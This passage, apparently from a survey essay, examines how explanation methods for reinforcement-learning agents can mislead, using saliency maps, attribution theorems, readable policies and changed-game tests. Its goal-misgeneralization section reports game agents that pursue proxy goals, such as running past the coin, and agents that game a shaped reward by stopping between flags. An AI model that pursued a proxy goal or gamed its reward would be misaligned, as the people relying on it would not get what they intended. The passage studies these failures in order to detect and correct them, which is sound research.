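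### Are altered screens a fair test?

Most of these maps and tests rely on screens that no game would produce. If blurring an object changes the network's output, the object may have mattered, or the network may have reacted to an input unlike those it was trained on. Atrey and colleagues raise this objection to saliency maps. Huber and colleagues saw a sign of the problem in their own tests, where agents sometimes gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the real one.

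The earlier paddle agent with the score b − p + 2·(b − o) acts exactly like agent A in training. But if we replace the opponent's height of 0.8 with 0.5, its score rises from 0.3 to 0.9, so a saliency map would mark the opponent's paddle as very important.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) responds to part of this objection. When a researcher replaces a feature in the input to a single trained model and the output changes, the replacement caused the change. Asking what the output would have been if the model had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model. Unfamiliar inputs are still a problem, according to the paper, because scores computed from them partly reflect chance factors in training, such as the random seed.

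Both points are right, and which one matters depends on what people want to know. The jump to 0.9 is a fact about the paddle agent, and it would matter against an opponent that didn't follow the ball. But it doesn't show that the agent's moves in ordinary games depended on the opponent's paddle.

Changing the game instead of the pixels avoids impossible images, but the new scenes may still be unfamiliar to the agent. An agent that always tunnels through one side of the wall may never have seen a tunnel on the other, so some of the change in the Breakout maps could come from the scene being unfamiliar.

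For tasks with a limited number of possible states, *STACHE* (2025) searches the states directly for ones in which the agent would act differently. It also finds the region around a given state where the agent's action stays the same. *STACHE* describes its fidelity as 100% because the method queries the agent itself, not a fitted copy. This guarantees that the agent would act as described in the states shown, but the agent may never meet those states. This kind of search is also impractical for screens with thousands of pixels.

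### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different results for the same agent. In the Amidar experiment with the altered score display, the correlation between changes in reward and changes in brightness was 0.26 to 0.29 for gradient maps but −0.02 to −0.10 for blur maps. Such a disagreement need not mean that one map is faulty. In the paddle example, agent A's own paddle had a gradient of −1 and a replacement score of 0, and both were correct because they measure different things.

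Beylier and colleagues allowed for such disagreements by comparing agents on the same screens, so any bias in a method towards large or colourful objects would affect all the agents alike. Their main results also held with other kinds of map.

Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a weakness, such as giving a score of 0 to any input that is already at its baseline. A stronger check is to change the game and see how the agent responds, as in the experiment that recoloured the bricks.

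Qing and colleagues note that each existing measure for evaluating explanations suits a particular type of explanation and that none is universally accepted. A deletion test, for instance, can rank two saliency maps but can't compare either with a decision tree.

### Testing methods on a machine with known workings

An explanation of a trained network is hard to check because nobody knows the true one. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a microprocessor that engineers understand completely. Even with perfect data, the methods produced results that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip is organised.

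Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software so that researchers can compute gradients through it. On all 64 games they tested, both of their versions matched a standard Atari emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel. Researchers could use a gradient method to find which byte of a game's code produced a particular pixel, and then check the answer against the machine.

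The gradients are partly artificial. A processor either jumps to another instruction or doesn't, and this choice has no useful gradient. Maier and colleagues keep the exact choice when the machine runs forwards but replace it with a smooth curve when they compute gradients. If a gradient method gave a wrong answer, the cause could be the curve rather than the method.

So far, a study of how joystick movements affect the screen has shown only that explanation methods can be tested on the console, and it has not ranked any of them. The console also differs from the agents that play on it, because engineers wrote its rules by hand while training shapes an agent's weights, so a method that works on one may fail on the other. Planted cues, like the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added to Atari screens, test a method on a real agent. But they show only whether the method finds those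 cues, and the cues that an agent picks up by itself may be much harder to see.

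## What can explaining a black-box agent establish, and what can it not?

Checks like these can show that an explanation is accurate, but people also need to know how much they can conclude from it. A post-hoc explanation "enhances" (Heuillet and colleagues' word) only what people know about an agent, so its value depends on which claims about the agent it can support.

### Four claims about an agent

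Someone who explains paddle agent A could make any of these claims, each stronger than the one above it:

| Claim | Example for agent A | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This output depends on this input here | Lowering the ball in this scene lowers the score | Change the input in this scene and record the output |
| The agent follows this rule in states it has visited | In its training games, it moves up whenever the ball is above its paddle | Compare the rule with the agent's actions in a fair sample of those states |
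| It will follow the rule in new states | It will still do so if the opponent stops following the ball | Test it in states of the new kind, or prove it from the network |
| It pursues this goal | It tries to return the ball | Test it where rival goals call for different actions, and check that it still acts competently |

Dependence is the easiest claim to establish. If moving the ball and keeping everything else the same changes the score, then the score depends on the ball. If the score doesn't change, the result is less conclusive, because the score may respond to some other change in the ball's height.

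Testing a rule about visited states requires a sample of them. If the rule matches the agent in all 1,000 states drawn at random from its games, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such states. The states must come from many different games, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Even then, the result shows what the agent does, not why. For agent A, the rule "move up if the opponent's paddle is above your own" would pass the same test.

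The 0.3% figure cannot be extended to new states, because nobody sampled any. Claims about an agent's goal are even harder to establish, because an agent that does badly in a new situation may be pursuing a different goal or may be unable to cope. Most of the saliency-map claims that Atrey and colleagues collected were about what the agent had learned or intended, and were based directly on a bright area on a map.

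### Reading dependence from a score

Changing an input and watching the output directly tests how the input affects the output. People often rely on an attribution score instead, and assume that a positive score means raising the input would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption can fail badly for a large class of methods.

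The class consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of terms that each use one input, every input gets the score it would get from its own term alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP with independent filling have both properties.

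Three small networks that take only the ball's height as input illustrate the problem. Each outputs 0 at the baseline height of 0.5 and 0.3 at the ball's actual height of 0.8.

| | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Attribution score | Effect of raising the ball slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Output rises |
| Network Q | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Output falls |
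| Network R | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No change |

Completeness requires the score to be 0.3 − 0 in each case. Linearity extends the problem to networks with many inputs, because adding terms for other inputs doesn't change the ball's score.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in any given way near the input and follow a few straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every local behaviour and every score, some model has both.

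Suppose a user must decide from the score alone whether raising the ball would raise or lower the network's output. The user's lowest chance of being right on any network whose output rises, plus their lowest chance on any network whose output falls, cannot exceed 100%. Tossing a coin reaches this limit with 50% and 50%, and always answering "rises" reaches it with 100% and 0%.

This result concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce a network like Q. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if slightly raising an input would help more than slightly lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to such small changes at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing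 on images. None of the networks were reinforcement learning agents, although agents use networks of the same kinds.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradients if the change is small enough. At 0.8, the gradients for the three networks are +1, −1 and 0, all correct. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, which is why the scores for the paddle agents earlier were informative. Nor does it apply to Shapley values with conditional filling, because they aren't linear in this sense, but they can give nonzero scores to inputs that the agent never uses.

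Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to define their question precisely and then query the model many times. For the ball, this means trying 20 heights between 0.7 and 0.9 and looking at the outputs. The approach suits trained agents, which take little compute to run, but someone has to know which question to ask, and that is hard with thousands of pixels.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of inputs is correlated, and proposes scoring groups instead of single inputs. In the paddle example, the ball and the opponent's paddle would get a joint score of 0.3, which would be correct for both agents but would not show which object each agent uses.

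### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explaining black boxes at all when the stakes are high. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model itself, and any simpler one must fail somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it. An explained black box also leaves people with two models to debug. Rudin concludes that decisions about bail or medical treatment should use models that people can read.

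Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The simple model can then match the predictions while using an input that COMPAS ignores. A surrogate policy that follows the ball makes the same mistake about paddle agent B.

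Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first, so her argument applies most directly to surrogate policies. Other explanations make narrower claims. "In this scene, lowering the ball lowers the score" is true of agent A, though it does not fully describe the agent. Similarly, a clip of an agent losing a game can be accurate without showing the games it won.

Rudin also answers this, arguing that a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. She shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may correctly mark the pixels that affect the labels, but they don't explain why the network chose one label over the other.

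Even if a surrogate has a 10% error rate, users who can query the agent can check whether the surrogate picks the same action in the state they care about, and set it aside if it doesn't. This check catches a wrong action, but a surrogate that picks the same action may still do so for a different reason than the agent. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions", which is a good name for a surrogate that has been checked only on recorded games.

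### What readability costs

Rudin calls it a myth that designers must give up performance to use a readable model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results to improve the data helped much more. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. She concedes that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but says she has never come across such a task.

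Her examples involve single predictions from inputs with clear meanings. For agents, the evidence is mixed. The trees fitted to simulated walking robots lost around half the reward, while a short program for driving a racing car worked better on new tracks than its network did.

Delfosse and colleagues offer a more favourable case, using games that appear on a screen. In their agents, called SCoBots, a program lists the objects on the screen, fixed formulas calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and a small neural network learns to choose actions from these. VIPER then turns the network into a decision tree. The table shows average scores on five of their nine Atari games after 20 million frames of training. "With help" means that people removed inputs they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

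| Game | SCoBot | SCoBot with help | Deep network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as deep networks. That is fair for most of these games, but in Boxing the SCoBot with help did clearly worse than the network. The networks may also have been weak baselines. On an older version of the games with different settings, the same kind of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The SCoBot with help scored 5,043 in Asterix on the newer version.

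The objects came from a program that reads the console's memory almost without error, which is more accurate than detecting them with a camera. When the researchers simulated an imperfect detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. However, the agents in this test used the neural network instead of the tree. Some screens are also hard to describe as a list of objects. In Ms. Pac-Man the player has to navigate a maze, and Delfosse and colleagues leave the representation of mazes to future work.

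Readable policies therefore lose little performance when a few named quantities describe the task well, and Rudin's advice is most persuasive for such tasks. It is still uncertain whether this holds for agents that control complicated bodies or must learn their own way to represent camera images.

### The Pong shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues found a real case of the paddle example when they read the decision tree of a SCoBot that played Pong. The agent chose its moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable cue because the ball flickers on screen.

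The tree alone couldn't settle the question, because it was a copy and the two inputs are so closely correlated, so Delfosse and colleagues changed the game. In one version the opponent was invisible but still played, and both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. In another, the opponent stopped moving after it returned the ball. Stopping the opponent is the better test because it removes only the link between the height of the opponent's paddle and the ball's, whereas hiding the paddle also makes the screen look unfamiliar.

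Saliency maps of the deep networks highlighted the ball and both paddles. Human players would see this as a sensible way to play, and it raised no concern. The maps correctly showed that the networks' outputs depended on the opponent's paddle, but they didn't show what the networks used it for.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to 17 Atari games. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway it stops all the cars, so the chicken can walk across the road unobstructed. In Space Invaders it moves the shields sideways by one to three pixels. They tested agents on about 30 such variations, and every kind of agent scored lower. SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall.

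They also had about 130 people practise one of 15 games and then play a changed version. People's scores rose in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best with the variations overall, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine.

Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often a random change would cause trouble. But the results do refute a claim people might easily make after watching an agent win, that it will keep playing well if the game gets easier.

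These results are weaker evidence for Blüml and colleagues' claim that every drop comes from a shortcut. Making the game easier for people rules out difficulty as the cause, but not unfamiliarity. People know what a parked car is before they start playing, but a network that has never seen a motionless car may respond erratically to it, even if it used to dodge cars for the right reasons. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in Pong, because the tree suggested a particular one and the changed game tested for it.

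### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Some agents keep their skills in a new situation but use them for something their designers didn't intend. In the game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

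Langosco and colleagues define this failure by comparing two accounts of a recorded run τ. One account supposes that the policy pursues some goal R, and the other that it is an arbitrary mechanism d, which they call a device:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

η is the probability assigned to each goal or device before seeing the run. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its runs are, on average, more probable under the first account. The same quantities can be used to find the most likely goal. Suppose "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" start out equally plausible. If a run past the coin to the end has a probability of 0.02 under the coin goal and 0.5 under the other, the second goal's probability rises to 0.5 / 0.52, or about 96%.

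This answer depends on which goals the researchers consider. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level instead of simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to tell the two apart, and the results supported moving right.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested whether its agents pursued a proxy, a goal that usually goes together with the intended one. The agents did well on levels where both goals call for the same behaviour. On the other levels, they failed at the intended goal but collected the reward for the proxy. A claim about the agents' goal needs both checks, because failure at the intended goal alone could mean that the agents were just lost.

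A success rate can also mislead about an agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent reached it in 55.50%, and the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. A scene in which the goals conflict is more revealing. In one, an agent that the researchers had trained differently turned back for a coin, while the standard agent stayed stuck.

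Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how much training can leave open:

- They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.
- In another maze, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, which required keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests.

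More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins elsewhere. The maze agents needed more variation, and kept relying on the cheese's usual location until it had varied over quite a large area.

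Testing agents on changed levels revealed all these cases without any explanation of the network. If the policy is readable, people can sometimes find the fault without such a test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, an agent whose policy is a small tree. In its training levels, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The misalignment was visible in the tree itself, and levels with random goals and lava served to confirm it.

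Looking inside a black box gives a less clear answer. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents that relied on their internal activity to decide when to ask did so only after they had already made mistakes, and further investigation suggested that this activity didn't represent the coin. Hilton and colleagues, by contrast, found features that responded to coins in their own CoinRun agent. The networks differed, but even a coin feature wouldn't prove that an agent seeks coins, because the agent might use it only to estimate how soon the level will end. Similarly, the maze agent whose "cheese channels" researchers edited tracked the cheese but still sometimes went to the corner.

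*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training. The study covers more than 100 ways of training, with over 250 test environments for each. If such predictions prove reliable, the record of an agent's training could be better evidence about its goals than an explanation of the finished network.

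### What explanations do for people

People may use an explanation to predict an agent's actions, decide how far to trust it, or pick out a bad agent. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another.

Heuillet and colleagues summarise a user study of the StarCraft II explanations built from a graph of causes. People who received them predicted the agent's actions significantly better than people who only watched it play or who received a list of relevant variables. They also rated the explanations as better, but their trust in the agent did not rise significantly. This isn't necessarily a shortcoming, because someone who comes to understand a mediocre agent has no reason to trust it more.

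More worryingly, the studies of VisionMask's maps and of written summaries both found that people liked the explanations, but neither showed a matching gain in understanding. Rudin warns that researchers can encourage misplaced confidence by showing a map only for the correct answer. If the maps for the wrong answers look the same, that map would look just as convincing for a network that is always wrong.

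People can like an unfaithful explanation, so a questionnaire can't detect unfaithfulness unless some of its questions have right and wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues describe a questionnaire for StateMask in which people watched recorded games with a coloured bar that showed how important each step was. They sensibly treat it as a qualitative evaluation and report fidelity separately.

The best evidence that explanations help comes from studies where people used them to spot bad agents, such as those of hint pixels and HIGHLIGHTS clips. In both cases the fault was visible in the material people saw. The choice of material therefore matters. In the Frogger study, according to Heuillet and colleagues, no single way of choosing clips suited every agent and situation, and agents with monotonous behaviour gave the method too little variety to work with. Showing every side of an agent wasn't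 best either, because seeing its best and worst moments in succession could confuse viewers.

Correctly predicting an agent's moves is also weaker evidence of understanding it than it seems. Someone who wrongly believes that paddle agent B follows the ball will still predict every move it makes in its training games. A user study can reveal the mistake only if it includes a scene in which the opponent's paddle and the ball are at different heights.

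### Retraining an agent with the help of an explanation

An explanation can also guide further training, which changes the agent itself. Cheng and colleagues discuss such methods. For example, a researcher with a simulator can restore a game at one of the critical steps that StateMask found and resume training from there, so that the agent gets more practice at the moments that decide games.

If the score improves, the explanation may have helped, but extra training might have raised the score anyway. A fair comparison would give a second copy of the agent the same amount of training from randomly chosen steps. A better score is also not evidence that the agent has stopped using a shortcut. If agent B resumes training in games where the opponent still follows the ball perfectly, it can learn to follow the opponent's paddle more precisely and still have no reason to look at the ball.

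Retraining changes the weights, so the earlier explanation describes the old agent. To know how the new one works, someone has to explain it again and repeat any tests in new situations.

Delfosse and colleagues used what they read in their trees to correct several agents. For Pong, they removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained. The new SCoBots could play both the ordinary game and the version with an invisible opponent. In Kangaroo, they added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the agents then completed the level. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* likewise reports that a corrected SYMPOL tree solved the levels with random goals and lava.

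A correction can also introduce a new fault. In Skiing, the player should race downhill between pairs of flags, but the reward for passing them arrives only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the player's distance from the next two flags, and the agents learned to stop between the flags. After the researchers added a second reward for speed, the agents skied down the slope at what the researchers describe as a human level.
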